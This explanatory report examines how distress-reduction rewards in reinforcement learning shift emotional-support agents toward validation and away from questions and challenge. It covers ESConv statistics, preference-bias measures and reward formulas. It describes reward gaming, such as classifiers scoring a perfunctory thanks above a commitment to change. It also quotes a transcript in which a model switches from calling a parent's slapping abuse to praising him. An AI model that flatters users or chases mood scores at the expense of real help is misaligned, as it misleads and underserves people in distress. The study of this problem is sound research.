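# How distress-reduction rewards shift the mix of validation, questioning and problem-solving in emotional-support agents

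## Emotional-support conversations and the strategies supporters use

An emotional-support agent is a language model that talks with a person in distress, such as someone who has lost a job, split up with a partner or fallen out with a friend. It offers the kind of help a friend or trained volunteer could give, not clinical treatment. In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) set out the task in the form most researchers now use. The agent should reduce the person's distress and help them understand and work through the problem behind it. Developers first trained these agents to imitate human supporters. Some now add reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises when the person (usually played by another language model) feels better. This reward measures the reduction in distress directly, but it measures progress on the problem only to the extent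 that the progress affects the person's mood.

The seeker is the person in distress, and the supporter is the person or agent trying to help. Suppose a seeker writes that her manager criticised her work in front of the whole team, and that she has decided not to speak to the manager again. A supporter could answer with validation, which tells seekers that their feelings are understandable: "That sounds humiliating, and anyone would be hurt by it." A question would be "What exactly did she say?" A suggestion might be "You could ask her for ten minutes alone and tell her how it felt." The supporter could also challenge the seeker by offering a different view of the events: "She may have been panicking about the deadline and not thinking about you at all."

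All four replies could belong in one good conversation, but they differ in how the seeker is likely to feel immediately afterwards. Training an agent to improve the seeker's mood could therefore change how often it uses each one, and the worry is that validation will crowd out the other three. A further kind of reply, endorsement, is easy to confuse with validation. Validation accepts only the seeker's feeling, whereas an endorsement such as "She treated you appallingly and you're right to cut her off" accepts the seeker's account of the events and her decision.

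### How training makes some replies more common

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a conversation. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, and π(y | x) is the probability it assigns to reply y after conversation x. A reward is a number that scores a completed reply or a whole conversation. Training makes high-scoring replies more probable, so the strategies in those replies become more common too. This changes the strategy mix, meaning the share of turns that each kind of reply takes up, without any explicit instruction to validate more or ask less.

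Policy-gradient methods make that change directly. The model writes some replies, a scorer grades them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters in the direction A · ∇ log π(y | x), where the advantage A is how much better the reply scored than expected. This makes a reply more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Two versions are common, and they differ mainly in where the expectation comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually trains a second network to predict the reward. It also limits the size of each step. If r is the reply's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the smaller of r·A and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A, where "clip" cuts r off at the two bounds and ε is often 0.2. Once a good reply has become about 20% more probable, pushing it further in the same step gains nothing. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)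 does without the second network. It samples several replies to the same conversation and compares them with each other, so that reply i has the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

For example, suppose a mood scorer gives the validation 8 points, the suggestion 5, the question 4 and the challenge 3. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 1.87, so the advantages are 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. The question's probability falls because it scored below the group's mean, even though it may well have left the seeker feeling slightly better. A different scorer could reverse the order and raise the question's probability.

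The reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO does not itself favour validation. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026) used it to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, sampling sixteen replies at a time. Their reward mostly measured how closely the model's sequence of strategies matched the one a human supporter had used at the same point, and it did not involve mood. Such a reward trains an agent towards the mix of strategies that human supporters use, whereas a reward based on mood may lead to a different mix.

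Preference training takes a different route. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from pairs of replies to the same conversation, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻), and minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] ),

where π₀ is the model before training, σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. In words, the preferred reply should gain probability relative to the rejected one. The pairs may come from human raters, but they may also come from a mood scorer that picks the reply after which the seeker felt better. In that case DPO carries much the same pressure as a mood reward.

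A user simulator is a language model that plays the seeker during training, and it often produces the emotion score as well. The horizon is the number of later turns that count toward a reply's reward. PPO and GRPO set-ups commonly penalize the policy for drifting away from the starting model, as DPO does through β, so the mix of strategies after training depends partly on the mix before it.

### ESConv, the standard collection of human conversations

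Much of the research on support strategies relies on one dataset, ESConv, which Liu and colleagues published with their definition of the emotional-support conversation task. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 146 studies of mental-health dialogue systems from 2020 to May 2024 and gives work on ESConv its own category.

Crowdworkers played both seekers and supporters. Of 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 passed a tutorial with eleven short lessons, one for each stage and one for each strategy, each with a quiz question. Before a chat, seekers described their problem and rated the intensity of their emotion from 1 to 5. About three quarters of the conversations were about something the seeker was currently experiencing, and the rest drew on past experience. Supporters picked a strategy from a menu before writing each message. Seekers rated the supporter's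 helpfulness after every two messages and rated their own emotion again at the end.

Seekers' average emotion intensity fell from 4.04 before the conversations to 2.14 after. Liu and colleagues read the fall as evidence that the support worked, and it may have, but they had selected the conversations partly for such a fall. They collected 2,472 conversations and dropped those that seekers left unfinished or that had fewer than 16 messages, which left 1,342. An automatic filter then kept 1,053, using criteria that included a fall of at least one point in the seeker's emotion intensity. The team checked the 130 conversations that missed this criterion but qualified on the others, concluded that most of those seekers had misread the scale, and revised and kept 92% of these conversations. There was also no comparison group of seekers who had chatted about something else.

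ESConv therefore consists, by design, mostly of conversations after which people reported feeling better. An agent trained only to imitate these conversations is already learning from examples chosen partly for distress reduction, before any reward is added.

### Three stages and eight labels

The framework behind ESConv adapts the psychologist Clara Hill's theory of helping skills, which has three stages. In exploration, the helper finds out what the problem is; in insight, the helper brings the person to a new understanding of themselves; and in action, they decide what to do. Liu and colleagues replaced insight with comforting, or support through empathy and understanding. They did so because insight usually requires reinterpreting what people do and feel, which is hard and risky for an inexperienced supporter. They recommended moving from exploration to comforting to action, but instructed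 supporters in the tutorial to adapt this order to the conversation.

Within the stages, supporters choose among seven strategies, and a further category covers everything else. The table gives an example of each from Liu and colleagues. It also gives each one's share of the labels in the later public release of 1,300 conversations, which Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2024) counted in *SweetieChat*.

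| Label | What the supporter does | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks about the problem | "Can you talk more about your feelings at that time?" | 20.7% |
| Others | Exchanges pleasantries, or does anything the other labels miss | "I am glad to help you!" | 18.2% |
| Providing suggestions | Proposes something to do | "Could you try to take a few deep breaths?" | 16.1% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Praises strengths, reassures, encourages | "You've done your best and I believe you will get it!" | 15.4% |
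| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience or feeling | "I also don't know what to say to strangers." | 9.3% |
| Reflection of feelings | Names the seeker's feeling | "I understand how anxious you are." | 7.8% |
| Information | Offers facts, opinions or resources | Research links sleep before an exam to better results | 6.6% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | Repeats the seeker's point more briefly | "It sounds that you feel like everyone is ignoring you." | 5.9% |

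The figures for the original 1,053 conversations are almost the same, with 20.9% questions and 15.6% suggestions. No strategy dominates, and the two labels closest to validation (reflection of feelings, and affirmation and reassurance) together make up about 23%, roughly as much as questions alone.

The mix of strategies changes as a conversation goes on. Liu and colleagues divided each conversation into intervals by progress and found that supporters rely on exploratory strategies such as questions early on, then move towards suggestions once they know the situation. Comforting strategies such as affirmation keep a fairly constant share throughout. The stages also overlap a good deal. The most frequent sequence of three strategies was a question, then affirmation, then another question, which made up about 2% of all such sequences.

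Conversation length therefore affects comparisons between agents. An agent whose conversations stop after five turns will have a higher share of questions and a lower share of suggestions than one whose conversations run to fifteen, even if the two behave identically for the first five turns.

### What the labels miss

ESConv has no label for challenging, a skill on Hill's list that means pointing out discrepancies or irrational beliefs that the person does not see or does not want to change. Liu and colleagues left it out because it usually takes professional experience. With the insight stage also dropped, ESConv supporters had no training in offering a different view and no label to select for it. Some surely did so anyway, and their messages are labelled "Others", "Information" or something else. A study that uses only the eight labels can therefore detect a fall in questions or suggestions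 but not in challenge, which is arguably the loss that would matter most.

The label "affirmation and reassurance" is too broad. It covers praise for a seeker's strengths, reassurance and encouragement, and only part of that is validation. Replies with this label can also endorse the seeker's view or plans. When one ESConv seeker complained that friends kept making jokes about his face, the human supporter answered, "I'm sure you are very handsome! They could just be jealous." The second sentence takes the seeker's side by guessing at the friends' motives. The small model that Liu and colleagues trained on ESConv gave a clearer endorsement under the same label. When a seeker wondered about cutting off contact for a while with a friend who drank too much, the model replied, "I think it's a great idea!"

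The steady share of comforting in ESConv could hide opposing trends within that category. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) labels "Emotional Validation" and "Affirmation" separately. In its dataset, which was expanded from machine-written conversations, validation was most common early and then declined, while affirmation became more frequent towards the end. The two trends would partly cancel out under a single label. However, synthetic conversations are weak evidence about human ones.

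The labels also overlap. In one ESConv conversation, the supporter asks whether the seeker has thought about talking to parents or a close friend, and this is labelled a suggestion. In *Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) built a system that asked the seeker whose friends mocked them, "Have you tried talking to them about it?", and this is labelled a question. The two replies serve nearly the same purpose. Similarly, telling a student that sleep improves exam results counts as information, although it is effectively advice.

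ESConv labels record what supporters meant to do, because supporters chose a strategy before writing each message. Reviewers later rechecked 2,545 messages and changed 139 labels. Researchers who label finished text are measuring something slightly different. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports reflection of feelings in only 3.4% of ESConv supporter turns, less than half the share in the original labels. A difference of a few percentage points between two studies may therefore come entirely from the labelling. Comparisons within one study, with one labeller and the same seekers before and after training, are much safer.

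Turns that contain several strategies cause a separate difficulty. In *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found more than one strategy in 2,525 of 13,767 supporter responses, about 18%, and one response contained seven. Zhu and colleagues, who divided the data slightly differently, found more than one in 17.7% of 15,325 turns. Most of those contained two strategies, and fewer than 300 contained three or more.

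When a turn can contain several strategies, a strategy's share of the mix can fall even if the agent uses it just as often. Suppose an agent uses one strategy per turn and asks three questions in ten turns, so questions make up 30% of its mix. If training then adds a line of reassurance to every turn, questions drop to three of 20 strategies, or 15%, though the seeker still gets three questions. Bai and colleagues reported absolute frequencies instead of shares for this reason. A claim that training an agent to improve mood "reduces questions" needs to be supported by the number of questions per conversation.

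### The human mix as a reference point

It is natural to treat the ESConv shares as the target and any departure from them as a fault. Several findings count against that.

The mix of strategies human supporters use varies a lot between datasets. Gong and colleagues applied one labelling scheme to ESConv, PsyDial and AnnoMI. PsyDial contains lightly edited turns from professional counsellors on a Chinese online service, with the clients' turns rewritten by a language model. AnnoMI contains staged demonstrations of motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a client's own reasons to change. Self-disclosure made up 11.9% of supporter turns in ESConv and 1.2% in each of the other two. Gong and colleagues attribute this partly to the supporters' roles, since peers share their own stories and professional norms discourage doing so.

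The PsyDial counsellors also gave fewer suggestions than the ESConv peers (8.6% of turns against 14.5%) and affirmed and reflected far more (42.3% combined, against 23.4%). They asked questions about as often (25.0% against 23.8%). So an agent that shifts from the ESConv mix towards more validation and less advice could be moving closer to how professionals talk, as long as it keeps asking questions. The comparison crosses languages and cultures, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it suggests that a drop in questions is a clearer warning sign than a drop in suggestions.

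Human supporters also don't seem to choose whatever brings the quickest relief. Gong and colleagues had a language model label the emotion in each seeker message, then checked whether distress was lower after a given strategy than before it. In ESConv, distress was lower after 48.2% of suggestions and 45.1% of affirmations, but after only 30.4% of questions, the strategy supporters used most. These are only associations, and much of the gap could arise because questions cluster early, when distress has usually not begun to lift. But supporters may also accept a less cheerful reply because of what they learn from it.

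The timing of strategies matters as well as their proportions, so an agent could match human supporters' proportions exactly and still ask questions at the wrong moments. Liu and colleagues had people chat with two versions of the same small model. One predicted a suitable strategy at each turn, and the other drew strategies at random in the ESConv proportions. Both could draw on roughly the same overall mix, but in 100 conversations people preferred the first version 56 times and the random one 36 times.

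Bai and colleagues found that raters preferred AI replies to those of human supporters. Six people with a background in psychology scored replies to 25 ESConv conversations on a seven-point scale. The human supporters' replies averaged 4.42 overall, compared with 5.28 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 5.60 for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, both prompted without any training on ESConv. The raters acknowledged favouring long, comprehensive answers, and they judged single replies without being in distress themselves or seeing how the conversation continued.

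## The strategy mix of language models before mood training

Judging how a mood reward changes an agent's strategy mix requires knowing the mix before training. Developers usually start from a language model that can already hold a supportive conversation and uses some strategies more than others. If the model rarely asks questions either before or after training, the reward has not changed its questioning, but someone who looked only at the trained agent could easily attribute the lack of questions to the reward.

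### Preference bias

Preference bias is a model's tendency to choose some strategies more often than the situation warrants. In *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure of this bias that several later studies adopted. They gave a model an ESConv conversation cut off partway and asked it to pick one of the eight strategies, then write the reply. They compared its pick with the strategy the human supporter had used at that point.

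The measure borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a method for ranking players from the results of their games. Each strategy i has a strength p_i, and the chance that it beats strategy j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). If the human asked a question and the model chose affirmation, affirmation has beaten question once. Let w_ij be the number of times the model chose i where the human had used j. All strengths start at 1, and each is then replaced by

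p_i ← [ Σ_j w_ij · p_j / (p_i + p_j) ] / [ Σ_j w_ji / (p_i + p_j) ].

Kang and colleagues repeat this for 20 rounds, dividing the strengths by their geometric mean after each round to keep them stable. They then scale the eight strengths to add up to 8, so a strength above 1 marks a favoured strategy. The preference bias, B, is the standard deviation of the eight strengths.

Suppose there are only two strategies, and the model affirmed on 30 turns where the human had asked a question, and asked a question on 3 turns where the human had affirmed. Affirmation is then ten times as strong as questioning. Scaled to add up to 2, the strengths are 1.82 and 0.18, and B is 0.82.

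Turns on which the model and the human agree do not affect the final strengths, so B depends only on how lopsided the disagreements are. A model that disagreed with human supporters constantly but evenly would score 0. With eight strategies, the maximum is √7 (about 2.65), reached when one strategy holds all the strength. A model that affirms too much can have the same score as one that questions too much. B is therefore useful for comparing overall skew between models, but only the shares of each strategy show whether questions are missing.

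### Chat models from 2023

Kang and colleagues ran their first test on 4,833 supporter turns. The table gives the percentage of turns for which each model chose a given strategy, and each model's preference bias.

| Supporter | Questions | Affirmation and reassurance | Suggestions | Other five labels | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 16.6 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 49.4 | |
| GPT-4 | 1.4 | 60.0 | 20.7 | 17.9 | 1.35 |
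| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 1.4 | 64.0 | 7.6 | 26.9 | 1.38 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 19.6 | 32.0 | 11.2 | 37.2 | 0.47 |

The two OpenAI models affirmed on at least 60% of turns and almost never chose a question. This imbalance mattered most early in a conversation. GPT-4's weighted F1 score, which measures agreement with the human choice on a 100-point scale, was 11.2 for exploration-stage turns and 21.0 for action-stage turns. Kang and colleagues also read sample replies and noticed that most models offered empathy before they had enough information about the problem.

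Two features of the test probably make the question rate look lower than it was. First, the prompt included the seeker's own description of the problem, the emotion and the situation, taken from a survey that human supporters never saw, so the models had less to ask. Second, the test counted each reply under the strategy the model declared before writing it, so a reply counted as affirmation could still end with a question.

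Neither feature explains LLaMA2-70B, which had the same background information and declared questions slightly more often than the humans did. Its prompt did include two worked examples, while the OpenAI models in the table had none. But giving GPT-4 two examples lowered its bias only to 0.90, nearly double that of LLaMA2-70B.

A more likely explanation is that this was the base version of LLaMA2-70B, without the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Kang and colleagues also tested Tulu-70B, which is LLaMA2-70B fine-tuned on instructions. With two examples, its bias was 0.90, and it scored 13.8 on exploration turns, compared with 19.1 for the base model. One pair of models isn't conclusive, but the comparison suggests that ordinary assistant training skewed the mix before anyone added a mood reward.

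Researchers disagree about why language models favor some support strategies over others. In *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025) report that two clinical psychologists on their team found OpenAI's GPT-4o dwelling on empathy when a seeker stayed in a low mood, which the team attributes to training on human preferences. In *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute the bias to what a model learned in pretraining, saying that it relies on familiar strategies where its knowledge is weak. Kang and colleagues thought the reasons were hard to determine even for open models.

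### Later models and other prompts

The skew persisted in newer models. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies*, measured it in several models before any strategy training by asking each to pick the most suitable strategy. On emotional support, GPT-4.1 had a bias of 1.38, LLaMA3-70B 1.54 and Qwen-32B 0.73. Zhou and colleagues found much higher values for two small models, 2.22 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.34 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, not far below the ceiling of 2.65. Small open models like these matter here because researchers can afford to run reinforcement learning on them.

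The prompt also has a large effect on bias. Two examples reduced the small models' bias to 1.19 and 0.81. Adding more examples can increase bias, though. ChatGPT's rose from 0.86 with two examples to 1.14 with sixteen because it began to overuse the catch-all label "Others". In Huang and colleagues' tests, asking a model to reason before choosing a strategy left GPT-4.1's bias unchanged and raised Qwen-32B's from 0.73 to 1.68. Results conflict on whether a model can reduce its bias by revising its own reply. Revision raised ChatGPT's bias in Kang and colleagues' study but roughly halved Qwen-2.5-7B's in Zhou and colleagues' study.

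Many developers fine-tune a model on human conversations before adding a reward, but this fine-tuning does not reliably remove the model's skew toward certain strategies. Zhou and colleagues' two models still had biases of 1.79 and 1.30 after fine-tuning on ESConv. Kang and colleagues reduced ChatGPT's bias to 0.36 by using a separate model to choose ChatGPT's strategies. They had fine-tuned that model on data in which every strategy was equally common.

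### Counting GPT-4o-mini's strategies

The most useful count for this question comes from 1,796 whole conversations that Kim and colleagues generated as training data for an agent meant to reinforce seekers' values, such as caring for others or deciding for themselves. GPT-4o-mini played both supporter and seeker. At each turn the supporter received the conversation so far, the values to encourage, and a reference reply from a model trained on Reddit comments. It decided whether to use the reference, chose one of the eight ESConv strategies and wrote its reply, all before any reward had shaped its choices.

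Kim and colleagues use the same eight categories as ESConv. The human column below uses Liu and colleagues' counts for their original 1,053 conversations. All figures are percentages of labels.

| Strategy | Human supporters | GPT-4o-mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 20.9 | 2.4 | −18.5 |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | 5.9 | 7.4 | +1.5 |
| Reflection of feelings | 7.8 | 7.6 | −0.2 |
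| Self-disclosure | 9.4 | 5.7 | −3.7 |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 16.1 | 39.7 | +23.6 |
| Providing suggestions | 15.6 | 37.2 | +21.6 |
| Information | 6.1 | 0.0 | −6.1 |
| Others | 18.1 | 0.0 | −18.1 |

Total variation distance puts a single number on the gap between two mixes. For shares p_i and q_i it is

TV = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|,

which equals the smallest fraction of turns that would need a different label to turn one mix into the other. The absolute differences in the table add up to 93.3 points, so the distance is about 0.47. GPT-4o-mini would have had to do something else on almost half of its turns to match the human mix.

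Part of that distance is trivial, since "Others" consists largely of greetings and thanks. Removing that label and rescaling the remaining shares to 100% gives a distance of 0.38. Questions then make up 25.6% of the human mix and 2.4% of GPT-4o-mini's. That gap is about three fifths of the model's total shortfall across the strategies it uses less than humans do.

The same formula applied to Kang and colleagues' figures, with their human turns as the reference, gives 0.47 for GPT-4, 0.49 for ChatGPT and 0.18 for LLaMA2-70B. GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are thus equally far from human supporters. Nearly all of GPT-4's excess over the human strategy mix is affirmation, while GPT-4o-mini's is split almost evenly between affirmation and suggestions.

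Rates per conversation show the same pattern. Human supporters asked about 3.0 questions per ESConv conversation, while GPT-4o-mini chose the question label 0.22 times. Its conversations were shorter (about nine supporter turns, compared with fourteen), but it still affirmed more often (3.7 times per conversation, compared with 2.3) and made more suggestions (3.4, compared with 2.2). Since questions cluster early, shorter conversations should have raised its share of questions.

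The set-up could still have lowered the number of questions, because a simulated seeker may volunteer so much that there is little left to ask, and an instruction to encourage someone's values can lead a model to praise their strengths instead. Kang and colleagues used real seekers' messages and no such instruction, yet found an equally low question rate in the OpenAI models. Because the two studies have different weaknesses, their shared result is more credible than either study's finding would be alone.

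The proportions of the other strategies are much less stable. GPT-4o-mini rejected the Reddit reference about 90% of the time, so Kim and colleagues had it reverse each decision and write a second reply. In these second replies, self-disclosure rose from 5.7% to 48.0% and affirmation fell from 39.7% to 6.1%. Suggestions barely changed, at 34.9%, and questions fell to 0.9%. Changing the prompt can therefore alter the mix as much as one might expect training to, so a before-and-after comparison needs to keep the prompt fixed.

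### An audit with gradual disclosure

In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) split support-seeking Reddit posts into fragments, because people rarely tell a chatbot everything at once. The posts averaged 6.7 fragments, and the fragments averaged 23 words. They sent the fragments one at a time to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which replied after each, giving 6,299 replies in total. A third language model then gave every reply up to three labels from the Social Support Behavior Code, which psychologists developed for coding support between partners.

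Llama gave advice in 58.9% of its turns, validation in 55.7% and encouragement in 34.3%. OLMo's rates were similar, at 57.6%, 62.5% and 42.3%. The two differed more on other strategies. OLMo expressed sympathy in 39.9% of turns and Llama in 3.1%, while Llama offered a different way of looking at the situation in 21.4% and OLMo in 2.0%. This last label, situational appraisal, comes closest to challenge, but it also covers gentle reframings such as telling people that feeling stuck is natural. The automatic coder agreed with human coders on this label only slightly better than chance.

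The advice figure is the most reliable of these, with fair to good agreement between the coder and two human annotators (Cohen's κ of 0.71 and 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The validation figure is much less reliable. On a shared sample, the coder found validation in 54.2% of replies, one annotator in 40.7% and the other in 14.8%, and the two humans barely agreed with each other (κ = 0.16). The code also defines validation as explicit agreement with the person's views or conduct, which conflates accepting a feeling with endorsing those views or conduct. The system prompt told both models to validate feelings and offer gentle encouragement, so high rates of both partly reflect following this instruction. The models also gave plenty of advice, which the prompt did not ask for.

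The audit's coding scheme has no label for questions, so the audit cannot confirm that they are scarce. Its transcripts show how a count that gives each turn only one label can miss them. When a sixteen-year-old wrote that he needed help and called himself stupid, Llama reassured him and then asked "What's going on?" The coder recorded validation, empathy and situational appraisal. The low rates in the earlier studies are best read as rates of turns devoted mainly to asking, and questions themselves are surely more common.

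Star and colleagues also found that the mix changes with distress, even though neither model had been trained on a mood reward. They used each model's internal activations to estimate how distressed it took the user to be. In Llama, the share of turns that taught facts or skills fell from 35.8% at no estimated distress to 8.3% at moderate or higher distress. It fell less in OLMo. Validation rose from 28.4% to 59.4% in Llama but did not change significantly in OLMo. Advice held steady in Llama and fell by 11.8 percentage points in OLMo. The exact sizes of these changes deserve little weight, because the models' internal estimates were higher than human judgments and so left few turns at the lowest distress level.

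Star and colleagues worry that affirmation displaces practical help. Their aggregate results support this for teaching, but less so for advice. One transcript better illustrates the risk that affirmation displaces challenge. A parent admitted slapping his children, and Llama told him plainly that this was physical abuse. When he replied that he had mostly kept himself under control but had failed those few times, it praised his courage and self-control. This shift from challenge to reassurance happened within one turn, without any mood reward.

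These results complicate any test of a trained agent. If the seekers tested after training are more distressed than those tested before, the agent may teach less and reassure more even if training did not change how it responds. Topic also matters. Llama gave advice in 66.4% of turns on posts from a forum for fathers, but 49.8% on posts from a women's forum. Both effects are further reasons to test an agent on the same seekers before and after training.

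### Comparisons with therapists and other chatbots

Therapists are a stricter reference point than ESConv's crowdworkers, especially on advice. Star and colleagues cite a behavioural assessment by Chiu and colleagues (2024), which found that language models often behave like therapists in low-quality therapy, offering problem-solving advice when clients share emotions. This fits GPT-4o-mini's 37.2% share of suggestions, which is more than double that of the ESConv peers and over four times that of the PsyDial counsellors.

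Raters may not notice which strategies a reply leaves out. In *When ELIZA meets therapists* (2025), 830 participants read replies to couple-therapy vignettes, some written by 13 therapists and some by ChatGPT. They could rarely tell which was which, and they generally rated ChatGPT's replies higher on key principles of therapy. The researchers suggest that the difference may come partly from ChatGPT's more positive wording. A format with one reply per vignette also puts questions at a disadvantage, because raters never see what the answers would have revealed.

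High human ratings are weak evidence that a model's mix of strategies is balanced. Kang and colleagues argue that less bias makes for better support, and ChatGPT's unsatisfactory replies fell from 16.7% to 8.0% when the separate planner chose its strategies. But the planner also chose more accurately, so the improvement may not come from lower bias. When ChatGPT revised its own replies, its bias rose, yet raters preferred the revised replies to the originals by 50.5% to 24.5%.

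Some chatbots ask more questions. *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses* (2025) classified 3,108 replies by the commercial chatbot SimSimi to users with depressive moods. Open-ended questions made up 21.8%, close to the ESConv share, and solutions only 7.1%. SimSimi predates modern language models, so these figures are weak evidence of how those models behave. A high question rate also doesn't guarantee good support. Nearly half of the replies the researchers extracted had nothing to do with depression, and one of the "solutions" was "Just do what you want and what makes you happy."

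### How a low starting rate affects training

A model that starts like GPT-4o-mini asks only 0.22 questions per conversation but makes 3.4 suggestions. A reward that discouraged both equally would therefore mainly reduce suggestions. In the human datasets, a drop in questions looked like the clearer warning sign, but many models ask so few questions to begin with that a drop would be hard to detect.

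A low starting rate also makes it hard for training to bring questions back. GRPO can compare a question with other replies only if the model writes one in the group it samples. If 2.4% of replies are questions and the model samples sixteen replies, the chance of at least one question is 1 − 0.976¹⁶, or about 32%. The other two thirds of groups provide no direct information about whether asking would have been better. This is a rough estimate because real rates vary from turn to turn, but it shows how questions can stay rare even when the reward would favour them.

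## What a distress-reduction reward measures, and when

Distress-reduction rewards rise when the seeker's measured negative emotion falls or mood improves. They differ in who reports the mood, when they report it, and how a score for a whole conversation is converted into a score for one reply. All three affect the mix of strategies, because a reward can favour a strategy only if the strategy's benefit appears by the last measurement.

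Let y_t be the supporter's t-th reply and s_t a mood score taken from the seeker's next message, with higher scores meaning a better mood. Many of the rewards fit the pattern

R(y_t) = w₀·s_t + w₁·s_{t+1} + w₂·s_{t+2} + …,

where the weights w set how much later moods count. A next-turn reward uses only the first term. A reward based on the end of the conversation puts all its weight on the last score.

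### The seeker's own rating

The most direct version is the drop in the seeker's rating of their own distress,

R = E_start − E_end,

with E on a scale such as ESConv's, from 1 to 5. It can credit any strategy that has helped by the end of the conversation, but every reply shares the same number. The starting rating often makes no difference to training. If GRPO samples several conversations with the same seeker at the same starting point, subtracting the group's mean cancels E_start, so the drop and the final rating give identical advantages.

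Asking people for ratings is too slow for training runs that need thousands of conversations, so developers have a model rate the text instead. Kim and colleagues tested how well language models could predict ESConv seekers' final ratings from the transcripts. The best predictor, GPT-4o-mini, reached a correlation of only 0.345, and its mean squared error (0.875) was higher than the error from always guessing 2 (0.768). Relief shows only faintly in what people write, and a reward computed from text reinforces the mood that seekers express.

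Kim and colleagues scored two seeker messages with a sentiment classifier that runs from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). A perfunctory "Thank you" scored 0.758. A message in which the seeker committed to making a change scored 0.583, probably because it included phrases such as "I know it's not going to be easy". A reward based on this classifier would favour the supporter's reply that came before the thank-you. If GRPO compared only these two outcomes, their advantages would be +1 and −1 regardless of the size of the gap, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

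Kim and colleagues used the same classifier to help decide when to end their test conversations. A conversation could end once the seeker expressed gratitude and scored at least 0.6, which the "Thank you" would satisfy but the commitment would not.

### Scores for a single turn

An early system, SUPPORTER, scored the tone of the supporter's reply as well as the seeker's. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation*, used a classifier f that rates how positive a message is. For a reply y at turn n, with x_t the seeker's message at turn t and M = 10 the maximum number of turns, the conversation-level reward is

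R_conv = Σ_{t=1}^{n} cos(πt / 2M) · [f(y) − f(x_t)].

The reward rises with how positive the reply is relative to what the seeker has written so far. This incentive grows over the conversation because the sum has more terms at later turns. One extra unit of positivity in the reply adds 0.99 to the reward at turn 1, 4.35 at turn 5 and 5.85 at turn 10. Zhou and colleagues intended this because they wanted empathy early and encouragement later.

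The turn-level reward brings in the seeker's next message, x_next:

R_turn = cos(πn / 2M) · cos( (π/2) · |f(y) − f(x_next)| ).

The reward is highest when the agent's reply and the seeker's next message are equally positive, so a gloomy reply followed by a gloomy message earns as much as a cheerful reply followed by a cheerful message. SUPPORTER also had no simulated seeker. It took the next message from ESConv, where a real seeker had written it in response to a human supporter, not the agent.

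The total reward weighted R_conv at 0.1 and R_turn at 1.0, and added two rewards for coherence with the conversation. Neither emotion term measures what the agent learns by asking a question. A neutrally worded question scores low on R_conv however useful the answer, while stock cheerfulness scores high. Among the older systems that Zhou and colleagues tested, the one with the highest R_conv often repeated generic lines such as "I am glad I could help you".

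*Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2023) introduced a different source of reward. In its system, PPDPP, a small planner chooses the strategy, language models play supporter and seeker, and another language model acts as critic. Kim and colleagues adapted this critic for a comparison agent trained to promote positive emotion. After each turn, their critic gives one of four verdicts ten times over, and the score is the average:

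s_t = (1/10) Σ_{i=1}^{10} v_i, with v = −1.0 for "feels worse", −0.5 for "feels the same", 0.5 for "feels better" and 1.0 for "the issue has been solved".

The biggest step on the scale is from "the same" to "better", which gains a full point, twice as much as moving from "better" to "solved". This spacing may favor validation over questioning, because validation may bring immediate relief, while a good question will often leave the seeker feeling the same as they answer it. But "solved" concerns the problem itself, so a suggestion that solves it can earn the top score.

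### Counting later turns

A question may pay off only when the supporter uses the answer. To capture this, Kim and colleagues' comparison agent adds up scores over a horizon of h seeker messages:

R(y_t) = Σ_{k=1}^{h} γ^{k−1} · s_{t+k−1}.

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later moods count for less. The reported results use h = 3 and γ = 1, so the next three messages count equally.

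Take the seeker whose manager criticised her in front of the team. Suppose validation makes her feel better at once, after which nothing changes for three turns. Suppose instead that the supporter asks what the manager said. She feels the same for three turns, and in her fourth message the problem is solved, thanks to a suggestion that drew on her answer. With γ = 1, the critic's values give these totals:

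| Messages counted | Validation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

Validation scores higher than the question under a next-turn reward or a three-message horizon. The question can score higher only when the fourth message counts. Its lead over four messages is then 1.5γ³ − 1, which is positive only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.87.

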